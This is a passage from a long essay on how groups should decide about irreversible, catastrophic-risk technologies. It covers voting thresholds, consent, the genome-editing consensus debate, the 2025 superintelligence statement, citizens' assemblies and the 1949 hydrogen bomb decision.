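Discussion spreads information, as Bostrom and colleagues want, but it can also spread one persuasive person's error. A sensible compromise is for judges to write down their conclusions before they talk to each other, so that the group can later see how many reached the same view independently.

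### Being outvoted

The judges in these examples all want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. In a real society, some people may gain from a technology while others lose.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), compare two costs of any voting rule. The cost of being outvoted falls as the rule requires more votes, and it disappears under unanimity because anyone who expects to be harmed can refuse. The cost of reaching agreement rises as the rule requires more votes, since there are more people to persuade and each has more to gain by holding out. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, so it requires more votes for decisions that could do more harm to the losers.

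Suppose a project would bring 51 people a gain of 1 each and 49 people a loss of 2 each. It would pass by majority vote despite a net loss of 47. A unanimity rule would block it, but would also block a project that brought 99 people a gain of 10 each and one person a loss of 1, unless the others compensated her. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) cites a reply to Buchanan and Tullock by the economist Guttman, who weighed these two mistakes against each other. If gains and losses are symmetrical, simple majority minimizes the total loss from the two mistakes.

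People who lose an ordinary vote can try to reverse it after the next election, which limits the harm of being outvoted, but people who lose a vote on releasing a gene drive may have to live with the result for good. This supports a stricter voting rule for irreversible decisions, though long negotiations can also cause permanent losses by delaying action.

### When a group can wait

Messner and Polborn show that the option to wait can make a group worse off, even though it never harms a person deciding alone, who can ignore it.

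In one model, a group votes on an irreversible project and can postpone the decision once. In each period, the project costs everyone the same amount and gives some people a benefit of 1 and others nothing. People know whether they would benefit now, but not whether they would benefit later.

Suppose the cost is 0.8 per period and everyone has an even chance of benefiting later. Somebody who benefits now expects 1 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 from going ahead, so she should oppose the project. But if a large group decides by simple majority, there is about an even chance that most people will benefit in the next period and impose the project on her. She would then expect 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so she expects about −0.15 from waiting. She therefore votes for a project she expects to harm her, because she would at least get today's benefit.

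The opposite happens with good projects. People who would not benefit from a good project today vote against it, hoping the group will approve it later, when they might benefit. A stricter rule makes later approval less likely, which weakens both temptations.

If each person has an even chance of benefiting in each period and all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best rule requires between 63.6 per cent (7/11) and about two-thirds of the votes. Simple majority would be best if the group could not wait, but it is the worst of all the rules from simple majority to unanimity when the group can. Even with the best rule, groups of more than five do worse on average than they would if they had to decide immediately or never.

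The group can avoid that last problem by requiring fewer votes in the first period than in the second. Messner and Polborn doubt that this would often work, because people could present an old project as a new one so that it needs fewer votes.

The figure of about two-thirds is not a recommendation for technologies that could end civilisation, because nobody in the model can lose more than the ordinary cost of the project and the voters don't share any risk of disaster. But the model does give a reason for supermajorities that doesn't depend on catastrophe. People may vote for an irreversible step they don't want because they expect others to take it later anyway. A country that fears its neighbours will eventually build a dangerous technology may reason in the same way.

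### Why voters may experiment too little

Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, studies a group that can try a risky reform and drop it later. People find out gradually whether they gain or lose from the reform, and they can find out only by trying it.

In a simplified example, three people are considering a reform, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being a winner. Winners would gain 3 a year and losers would lose 1. A trial would cost each person 2 and reveal who the winners are. The three would then either keep the reform for ten years or drop it.

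If the three people agreed to keep what they tried whenever the total gains exceeded the total losses, one winner would be enough, and the trial would be worth 3.12 to each person, well above its cost. Under majority rule, two losers would outvote one winner, so the trial would be worth only 1.84 to each person. That is less than its cost, so all three would vote against the trial.

Strulovici calls this danger "winner frustration". The opposite danger is the "loser trap", in which the winners form a majority and impose the reform on everyone else for good. Both dangers lead voters to experiment less than would be best for the group. If keeping the reform required unanimity, nobody could fall into the loser trap, but winners would be even more likely to lose what they had gained. Under a unanimity rule, the trial in the example would be worth only 0.24.

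Strulovici proposes raising the number of votes needed to continue the reform over time, on a schedule fixed at the start. If the reform is good, more people should discover over time that they are winners, so it should be able to win the larger number of votes required each year. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt such designs. Freer, Martinelli and Wang tested a similar problem in *Collective experimentation* (2020), and groups did better under simple majority than under the rule that was best in theory.

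Strulovici's main result applies to reforms where the news is good, meaning that someone discovers she has gained. With a dangerous technology, the news is more likely to be an accident. Strulovici finds that when the news is bad, a group may stop experimenting either too early or too late. Strulovici also assumes that the group can go back. The model is therefore a useful warning against excessive caution about trying an AI system in a few hospitals, but not about releasing an organism that spreads by itself.

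### Leaving the risk to the next generation

*Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models generations that decide in turn whether to keep using a technology. Each generation lives for two periods and decides while it is young. Using the technology benefits only the young, but if the technology is dangerous, each use may cause a catastrophe that harms both the young and the old. Nobody knows whether it is dangerous, but every use without a catastrophe makes the next generation more confident that it is safe.

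This gives the young two opposite motives. If their successors are going to take the risk anyway, the young may as well take it first and enjoy the benefits. But if they use the technology and nothing goes wrong, their successors will be more willing to use it, and might cause a catastrophe when today's young are old. Pitsuwan finds that generations can use the technology too much or too little, depending on what each expects of the next.

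Suppose the benefit is a fifth of the damage that a catastrophe does to each generation in one period, a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe half the time, and the next period counts 0.8 times as much as this one. The percentages below, calculated from Pitsuwan's formulas, are the highest chance of the technology being dangerous at which people would use it.

| Catastrophe | Best policy for all generations | What self-interested generations might do |
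|---|---|---|
| Lasts one period | 43% | 29% to 67% |
| Irreversible | 11% | 18% to 29% |

If the catastrophe is temporary, self-interest might lead to the right policy by luck. If it is irreversible, the young have no reason to rush, because they would still suffer the damage in old age. But in this example every generation is too reckless, because most of the damage falls on people born later.

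Giving the old an equal say makes society too cautious when a catastrophe is temporary, so Pitsuwan would give the young more than half the power. This advice doesn't hold in the irreversible example. Extending the same equations shows that an equal say would lower the range to 12.5–17 per cent, closer to the best policy but still above it. Sharing power among the living can't fully protect people not yet born. Who belongs to the electorate is a separate question.

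The model also assumes that the old gain nothing from the technology. This assumption would be wrong for a treatment that slowed ageing, because the old would have more reason than the young to hurry, as in Bostrom's timing model.

### Giving everyone a veto

A unanimity rule gives the strongest protection to a minority that would bear the harm, because anyone who wants to go ahead has to persuade or compensate every member. That protection matters most when the harm can't be undone.

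Requiring unanimity also reverses the unilateralist's curse. If any one of five people can block an act with a true value of +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that someone will. This is the same as the chance that at least one of them would carry out an act worth −1 if each could act alone. With the 21 judges, a safe technology would win unanimous approval about once in 1,800 votes. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess does not, so he has to stay.

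Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its resolutions. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, and others may come from an honest disagreement about what is good for the world, but either kind blocks the resolution.

A country with a veto can also demand something in return for its consent. Suppose a technology would bring a group of 20 countries a total benefit of 100, and each country refuses to agree unless it receives 10. Together they demand 200, so the agreement fails even though all of them could have gained. A country could also block the technology to win a concession on fishing or trade. The 15-vote rule for 21 judges makes this kind of bargaining harder, because seven members would have to hold out together.

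Requiring unanimity is much less of a safeguard if the members think alike. For example, the OpenAI managers who can each veto a training run may all rely on the same safety tests. If those tests miss a danger, no manager will see a reason to use the veto.

### Should stopping need fewer votes?

If a group of 21 needs 15 votes to proceed, any seven members can block a proposal when it comes to a vote. After approval, the number needed to stop the work depends on the default. If the approval lasts until a majority cancels it, stopping the work takes 11 votes. If it expires at every stage unless 15 members renew it, seven members can still stop the work by withholding their votes.

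Requiring the group to renew its approval is the better default for work that approaches a threshold in stages. Until the last stage, the group can still refuse to cross, and wrongly going ahead is much worse than wrongly stopping. The information may also have changed since the first vote. Once the group has crossed an irreversible threshold, a rule that makes stopping easy no longer helps.

Rejected proposals that come up for another vote need similar care, because any later approval is final. Suppose the 21 judges vote 20 times on the same dangerous technology and make fresh, independent mistakes each time. Under simple majority, there is a 41 per cent chance that they will approve it at least once. If approval requires 15 votes, the chance is 0.2 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse with repeated votes in place of many people. A group could reduce the danger further by refusing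 to vote again until somebody has new evidence.

There are good arguments against making it too easy to stop a project. Messner and Polborn find that when a group may be able to cancel a project later, cancelling it should also require a supermajority, because otherwise people vote only for what suits them today. Strulovici's frustrated winners would also be less willing to start a trial that others could easily end. Both arguments weaken as the possible loss grows. Still, if a single member could stop the work permanently, many good projects would fail. A small minority could instead be allowed to pause the work for, say, three months, so that a mistaken pause would not delay it for longer. Extending the pause would require more votes.

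Whether the number of votes needed to go ahead should rise or fall over time depends on what the votes measure. If they are judgements about danger, the group needs fewer of them as better evidence makes each one more reliable. If they show who is benefiting, as in Strulovici's model, the group should require more of them as time passes. A group could vote separately on whether a technology is safe enough and whether people want it, so that enthusiasm about the benefits doesn't count as evidence of safety.

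The stricter rule should apply to whichever choice is harder to undo, and sometimes that choice is to stop. For example, once a geoengineering programme has masked decades of warming, halting it suddenly should require a supermajority.

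## Whose agreement is needed

A voting rule sets how many people have to agree, but somebody must first decide who gets a vote. If Pearl Buck's account is right, Arthur Compton chose the acceptable risk of the Trinity test on behalf of about 2.3 billion people. The managers who can veto a training run at OpenAI all work for OpenAI. Many people think something is wrong with this, and their argument is short:

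1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people owes them a justification.
2. A technology that could cause a global and irreversible catastrophe imposes a serious risk on everyone.
3. So no company or country may impose that risk alone.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. A pilot who makes an emergency landing on a motorway puts drivers at risk without asking them, but has a good justification. The argument also needs the premise that a risk this large can be justified only with the agreement of the people exposed, or of somebody entitled to agree for them. Most of the dispute is about that premise.

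### Risks that nobody agreed to

The philosopher Robert Nozick believed in strong individual rights, but he concluded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he could not forbid people to endanger others without permission. Almost everything people do carries some small chance of injuring a stranger, and he saw no principled way to decide which probability is too high. One solution is to let people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Nozick objected that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that people would still live in fear. He therefore allowed a society to prohibit some risky acts, provided that it compensates the people disadvantaged by the prohibition, such as a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive.

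Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. A company could pay people beforehand, but if they can't refuse the money, the company is forcing them to sell their safety. Nozick's rule also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to ban a technology, because the ban may disadvantage patients waiting for a cure, and money is little use to those who die before they get one.

Driving seems to be a counterexample to the extra premise, because pedestrians never agreed to let other people drive. One answer, given by the legal scholar George Fletcher in 1972, is that drivers expose each other to roughly equal risks and each gains from being allowed to drive, whereas somebody who uses explosives imposes a risk on the neighbours that they don't impose in return. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly thinks that people have a right not to face risks from others unless the risk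 is part of a fair system that works to their own advantage.

Driving also has a kind of collective permission. Legislatures set speed limits, voters can replace the legislators, and every accident leaves people alive who can change the rules. So ordinary life shows that people don't need everyone's permission for every risk they impose. It gives much less support to a company that imposes a risk on the whole world without permission from any public body. That risk is also not mutual, since a farmer in Malawi does nothing that endangers an AI company in California.

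Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an act by whether it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick asks whether people should judge a risk by everyone's prospects beforehand or by what happens to the victims. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. The other would have a 99.9 per cent chance of protecting each child completely and would otherwise fail, so about 1,000 would die. Frick thinks that choosing the second vaccine can be justified because it gives every child better prospects, even though a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child left with a disability.

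By this test, a dangerous technology might be justifiable without a vote if it improved everybody's prospects. This condition is hard to meet because people's prospects differ. In Bostrom's timing model, launching superintelligence at a 20 per cent risk would be good for somebody who expected to live ten more years but too early for somebody with sixty years left. The older person's gain doesn't justify the launch to the younger person.

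Frick's example also states the odds, whereas nobody knows the odds for superintelligence. A person could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company that would profit from a launch estimate the risk on her behalf. The best support for the extra premise seems to be that people need a say partly because nobody else can be trusted to judge the gamble for them.

### Three kinds of consent

Actual consent is the kind a patient gives before an operation. Eight billion people cannot all give it, since some are infants and at least one adult would refuse. Requiring it from everyone would give each person a veto. This requirement would also be hard to apply evenly, because people who would die during a delay never agreed to the delay.

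Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If you would have sold your painting for 100 dollars on Monday, before you learned what it was worth, a buyer can't demand it at that price on Tuesday. Asking what people would accept is still a useful check on a plan, but it becomes dangerous when a developer imagines everyone's answer and treats it as permission.

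Representative consent comes from a person or body that others have authorised to decide, such as a parliament. People who lose the vote haven't consented to the result, but they had an equal part in making it. This is the only kind of consent that could work for a large population, and it covers only the people represented. The American government represents about 4 per cent of humanity, so even its unanimous approval could not authorise anything on behalf of the rest.

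### Everyone affected, including people not yet born

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes. He concluded that anyone whom any possible outcome might affect should have a vote. This is absurdly broad for most decisions, since it could give Brazilians a vote on Norwegian taxes, but it suits decisions that risk extinction, because extinction would affect everyone.

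The principle doesn't settle whether everyone should have an equal say. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes. In a catastrophe everyone would lose their life, but the young would lose more years of it, and the sick may have more to gain from success. A rule that weighted votes by stakes would have to either treat everyone's stakes as equal or count these differences.

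Future people are the hardest case. They can't vote, and the philosopher Derek Parfit observed that large decisions change who is born. Someone born after a bad policy therefore often can't complain that a better one would have made her better off. Extinction raises a further problem because the people who lose most would never exist. A contractualist who considers only actual people's complaints may give their loss no weight, while a utilitarian may give it nearly all the weight.

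Several countries have tried to represent future people:

- Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001. He could examine bills and ask for time to do so, which could delay them. Parliament let the office lapse after one term.
- Wales has a commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but cannot block anything.
- In Yahaba, a Japanese town, organisers asked some residents to speak as people living in 2060. Those groups gave long-term projects more priority than groups speaking for the present.

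The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposes letting a third of a legislature delay a law until after the next election if the law might seriously harm future people.

Living people choose all these representatives, and future people cannot correct them. The representatives can be fairly sure that future people won't want a poisoned planet, but they can't be as sure how much living people should sacrifice to prevent one. The power to delay that Ekeli proposes suits irreversible decisions best, because later generations can repeal most other bad laws themselves.

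### Experts or everyone?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unusual group has too much influence over how the world thinks about existential risk. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the beliefs that humanity should explore radically enhanced forms of life, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes the second belief. Much of the field's money has come from a handful of billionaires.

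Cremer and Kemp define democracy as a procedure in which people with equal power deliberate and then combine their preferences, for instance by majority vote. They give three reasons for democratic judgement. First, the future of the species is a communal project, so excluding anybody's view needs a compelling argument. Second, large and diverse groups make better decisions than small ones. Third, voters act as a safety mechanism, since they are unlikely to tolerate a risk that could kill them.

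Precautions against technological risk also need the agreement of the people who would live under them. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" discusses fitting everyone with a device that records them continuously, so that the authorities could stop anybody from building a weapon. Some people may accept that for the sake of survival and others may find it appalling, so experts shouldn't make the choice for them.

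The first reason is the most persuasive. The second relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. Their result assumes that people recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it, which nobody could do with the question about strangelets. Diversity should still reduce the shared mistakes that make a panel of similar judges unreliable.

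To support the third reason, Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. But a democracy built and used the first nuclear weapons without asking its voters. They also mention the complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If that complaint is right, democratic judgement errs towards refusal, which can be harmful but is usually reversible.

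The case for expert judgement is simplest when the question is factual. A referendum in 1942 could not have shown whether an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Most voters also have little reason to study a hard subject, because a single vote almost never changes the result. And some questions are dangerous to ask in public, such as whether a particular change would make a virus more deadly.

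Experts could estimate the size of the risk, and the public could decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit. This division would have suited the particle colliders better than it suits AI, because AI experts' estimates are so far apart. Somebody has to decide which experts to believe, and expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to do that.

### "Broad societal consensus"

The clearest attempt to make public agreement a condition for crossing a threshold concerns heritable genome editing. This means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos that will be used to start a pregnancy, so the child's descendants may inherit the change. By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR, had made such changes much easier.

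In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. In the closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the twelve organisers called it irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The organisers reasoned that an edited gene would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay in one country.

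This danger is real but slow, because an ordinary edit, unlike a gene drive, doesn't copy itself. A person with one edited copy who has two children passes it on to one of them on average, so the edit stays about as rare as it began unless it helps or harms its carriers. Editing one child therefore puts her and her descendants at risk, but hardly anyone else. The better reasons for consulting everybody concern widespread editing, which the organisers feared could deepen inequality or be used coercively.

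The condition soon began to weaken. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) reported that the committee's co-chair, Alta Charo, thought the technique was "not ready now" but might one day be safe enough to attempt. In July 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics also found that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that both reports called for extensive public participation. The German Ethics Council, cited in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, noticed that the prevailing view had shifted from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known.

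In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing the virus to his children. Many laboratories could have attempted this, and the one that did decided for all of them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that there is still no proof the girls are protected from HIV.

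He Jiankui's announcement came just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. The organisers condemned his experiment for its weak medical purpose, poor design and secrecy. But their closing statement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), did not repeat the requirement for consensus, which He had just ignored. They asked for "attention to societal effects", predicted that public acceptability would vary between jurisdictions, and called for a pathway towards clinical trials.

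In 2019 Eric Lander and other scientists and ethicists, several of them from the 2015 committee, called for a temporary worldwide moratorium. A commentary on Medical Xpress (2019) replied that a moratorium should itself need broad societal consensus, because it would deny everyone the possible benefits of the research. This is a fair objection to experts speaking for the public. But if both proceeding and pausing require consensus, a divided society can do neither. One of them has to be the default, and a pause is easier to reverse than an inherited change.

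A third summit, held in London in 2023, found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". The organisers said society would need a broad debate before anybody went ahead, NPR Illinois (2023) reported. That condition is much easier to meet than a requirement for consensus.

In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy developers and researchers called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of evidence for safety, the small number of uses and the absence of global ethical consensus. Their statement has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). They repeated the call that November, after reports of commercial efforts to normalise the practice.

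In July 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reported two studies in which researchers edited early human embryos with a newer method that changes one letter of DNA at a time. The older method had sometimes caused large unintended changes, perhaps even the loss of whole chromosomes. But researchers still can't check every cell of an embryo without destroying it, so they can't be sure that an edit reached all the cells that matter. The medical need is also small, because parents at risk can usually test embryos and choose an unaffected one.

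Hunt says 70 countries have laws against heritable editing, and Wits University reports that no country's law explicitly permits it. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on the subject from its guidelines in 2025 after critics asked for wider consultation, and a national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision. One participant, the law professor Donrich Thaldar, argued that the choice belongs to parents as part of their constitutional freedom to reproduce, and that the state would have to justify any restriction.

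### Did anyone define the consensus?

None of the three summit committees specified whose agreement would count, how anyone would measure it or how much would be enough. Lander's group proposed letting each country judge whether it had a consensus at home. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher on the 2015 committee, treated consensus as a way of working towards a shared decision, not necessarily a unanimous one. *Human genome editing*, a paper on preventing rogue experiments, says that general agreement by everyone on every issue might never be reached, and that giving the community a real opportunity to take part would be enough.

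These are three different standards, and a society could meet one while failing the others. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* (Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the demand for consensus became less prominent after 2015, as reports focused more on the conditions under which editing might be acceptable and less on whether to do it at all.

No one can show that an undefined condition has been met, so opponents of a technology can treat the condition as a permanent barrier and people who want the technology can ignore it. The ten-year moratorium at least has an end date, but the moratorium's supporters would face the same question in 2035. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt still considered the public dialogue inadequate (*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*).

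### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a demand with a similar structure. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The number of signatories later passed 71,000.

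The institute also published a poll of Americans, which Hardin (2026) summarises in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64 per cent thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

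The 64 per cent covers only the first condition, so it doesn't show that those people also want a public veto over a system that scientists consider safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure counts everyone outside the 5 per cent, including anyone with no opinion. It is also easy to agree with waiting until something is safe when the question leaves out the drawbacks of waiting.

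In a Gallup survey published a month before the statement, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development. So many people still supported caution when the question mentioned a drawback. But that question was about rules for AI in general, and people can want rules without wanting a prohibition.

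The critics focused on how the prohibition would work. Dean Ball, who later wrote the essay against "handoverism", argued that any concrete version of the policy would be much less appealing to sign because it would need a global body with enormous power. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball objected most to the wording about safety. Ball would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how safety research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe.

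Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander, who writes about AI, defended general statements because they let people learn how many others agree before working out a plan. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would ask for an acceptably low risk instead.

These replies justify signing a statement but not leaving its terms undefined forever. Reformers eventually had to choose a working age. The statement's supporters already use two definitions of superintelligence, since the statement refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks and the announcement to "most". They also disagree about what they are asking for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, although its text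 calls for a prohibition.

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology had ever met such conditions. In vitro fertilisation probably would not have. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that making babies outside the body was against God's will, but by 1978, after the first such birth, a majority approved. Public support sometimes comes only after people have seen a technology work, which is a good reason not to require it in advance for a fertility treatment, whose failures harm few people. This argument is weak for a technology whose failure could kill everyone, because no one would survive to reconsider.

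Public buy-in is also easier to define than the critics suggest. Lawmakers could specify the question, the population and the share of support they require. If strong support meant two-thirds in favor, support for the prohibition in the institute's own poll would fall just short. OpenAI avoided the issue differently in November 2026. It left society to decide how far AI should surpass people but proposed no procedure.

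### What people choose after deliberating

Ordinary polls collect opinions that people may have formed in seconds. In a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, organizers bring together a group of people, often chosen at random, give them evidence and time to question experts, and then ask what they think.

In 2017 South Korea used a panel of 471 citizens to help decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The citizens studied the question for several weeks. At the start, 36.6 per cent of them wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6 per cent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5 per cent wanted to finish them and 40.5 per cent did not. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The government completed the reactors.

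Citizens there became more willing to accept a technology that many experts think the public fears too much. On climate change, by contrast, Cremer and Kemp point to assemblies that recommended sweeping new policies, including laws against large-scale destruction of nature. Deliberation therefore doesn't seem to push people consistently towards caution or risk.

In 2022 a British citizens' jury on embryo editing brought together 21 people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions. After four days, a large majority wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow editing for serious conditions. The jurors knew more than most people about living with such conditions, but they can't represent the general public, and the organisers did not choose them for that purpose.

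The Dutch "DNA dialogues" held 27 meetings between 2019 and 2021 to try to reach a wider public, but some groups were still missing. Geuverink and colleagues warn that such events usually attract educated, affluent people who already trust science. They planned to use theatre, music and local community figures to reach others in a second round. They aim to help people "agree and disagree more precisely" rather than reach consensus, and elected politicians would still make the decision.

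Deliberation about AI has mostly concerned more ordinary systems. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. The result is little evidence of what people think about superintelligence, but the poll shows that one company could organise the same discussion in four countries at once.

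In 2020, John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing with at least 100 members. An assembly of 100 can misrepresent world opinion, because even if the world were evenly divided, 100 people drawn at random would split 60 to 40 or wider about once in eighteen draws. With 1,000 people this would practically never happen, and they could still talk in small groups, as the Koreans did.

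## Making a decision not to proceed hold

A vote against crossing a threshold achieves nothing if somebody crosses it anyway. It also seems wrong to say that a group decided to cross if it had no way to refrain. An example in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* tests this premise. Somebody carries a sleeping man into a room where a friend he longs to see is waiting, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted, and stays, without knowing that he can't leave.

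A choice about an irreversible risk protects people only if bad news could still lead to a refusal, and in that sense the premise holds. A society that welcomes a technology it has no power to stop can be said to have chosen it, just as the man can be said to have chosen to stay. But its choice protects nobody, because the technology would have arrived even if the evidence had turned out badly.

A country can nearly always refuse to build a weapon, but it often can't keep the weapon from existing, because its rivals may build one. The country and its rivals could prevent that together if each could count on the others to refrain. The United States faced this problem with the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

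### The hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond with an intensive effort to build "the Super". The Super, or hydrogen bomb, would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse. The Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for advice, and they met under Robert Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October.

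The advisers thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once scientists could ignite the fuel, they could make the explosion larger by adding more fuel, which was cheap. A bomb that an aircraft could carry would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. The advisers also stressed that only a test explosion could confirm that a design worked.

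All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what kind of refusal to recommend.

- **The majority annex.** Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced" and might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built and used one, America could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped to limit war by setting an example.
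- **The minority annex.** Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. No inspectors would be needed, because existing instruments could probably detect a test. They too relied on the atomic stockpile if somebody broke the pledge.

The minority's plan gave the Soviet Union a reason not to build the bomb, since breaking the pledge would free the Americans to build it too. Under the majority's plan, the Soviet Union could have had the bomb while the United States did not. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Fermi reluctantly concluded that America had to build the weapon if the Soviets did.

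The historians also found that most of the scientists changed sides, some more than once. Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and urged work on it from 1947 until that October.

### "We have no choice"

The commissioners told Truman that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to their memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. They were split three to two against the bomb. Truman asked three people to advise him: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman.

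In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what followed. Few people knew there was anything to decide. Even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Fermi and Rabi followed the secrecy rules and did not lobby for their pledge. Supporters of the Super lobbied hard, including Senator Brien McMahon, who sent Truman a 5,000-word brief.

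None of the three advisers' staff studied the pledge, and Bundy found no evidence that Acheson did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not keep the Soviets from getting it. The three advisers met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By one account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everybody nodded, he said that in that case "we have no choice."

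Truman could have offered the Soviet Union a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, as the Fermi-Rabi pledge effectively proposed, and built the bomb if Stalin refused. But his advisers gave him only two options, to build it or to renounce it unilaterally. Bundy thinks he chose correctly between them.

The last attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb came in 1952, after American physicists had found a workable design. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, argued privately that the first test would end any chance of keeping such weapons out of the world. He and Oppenheimer belonged to a disarmament panel that considered the timing of the test. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record its meeting that May. Bundy was the panel's secretary, so he was not a detached historian of these events.

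Acheson would not change the plan, and nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. Truman rejected a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election, because he thought waiting would let politics affect national security. The United States exploded the device, called Mike, three days before the vote.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb predated Truman's announcement. According to Goncharov, a historian of the programme, a September 1945 memo to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, suggested using atomic bombs to fuse light nuclei. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) reports that Soviet leaders made the hydrogen bomb a high priority after their atomic test of August 1949, partly to counter what they saw as an American threat.

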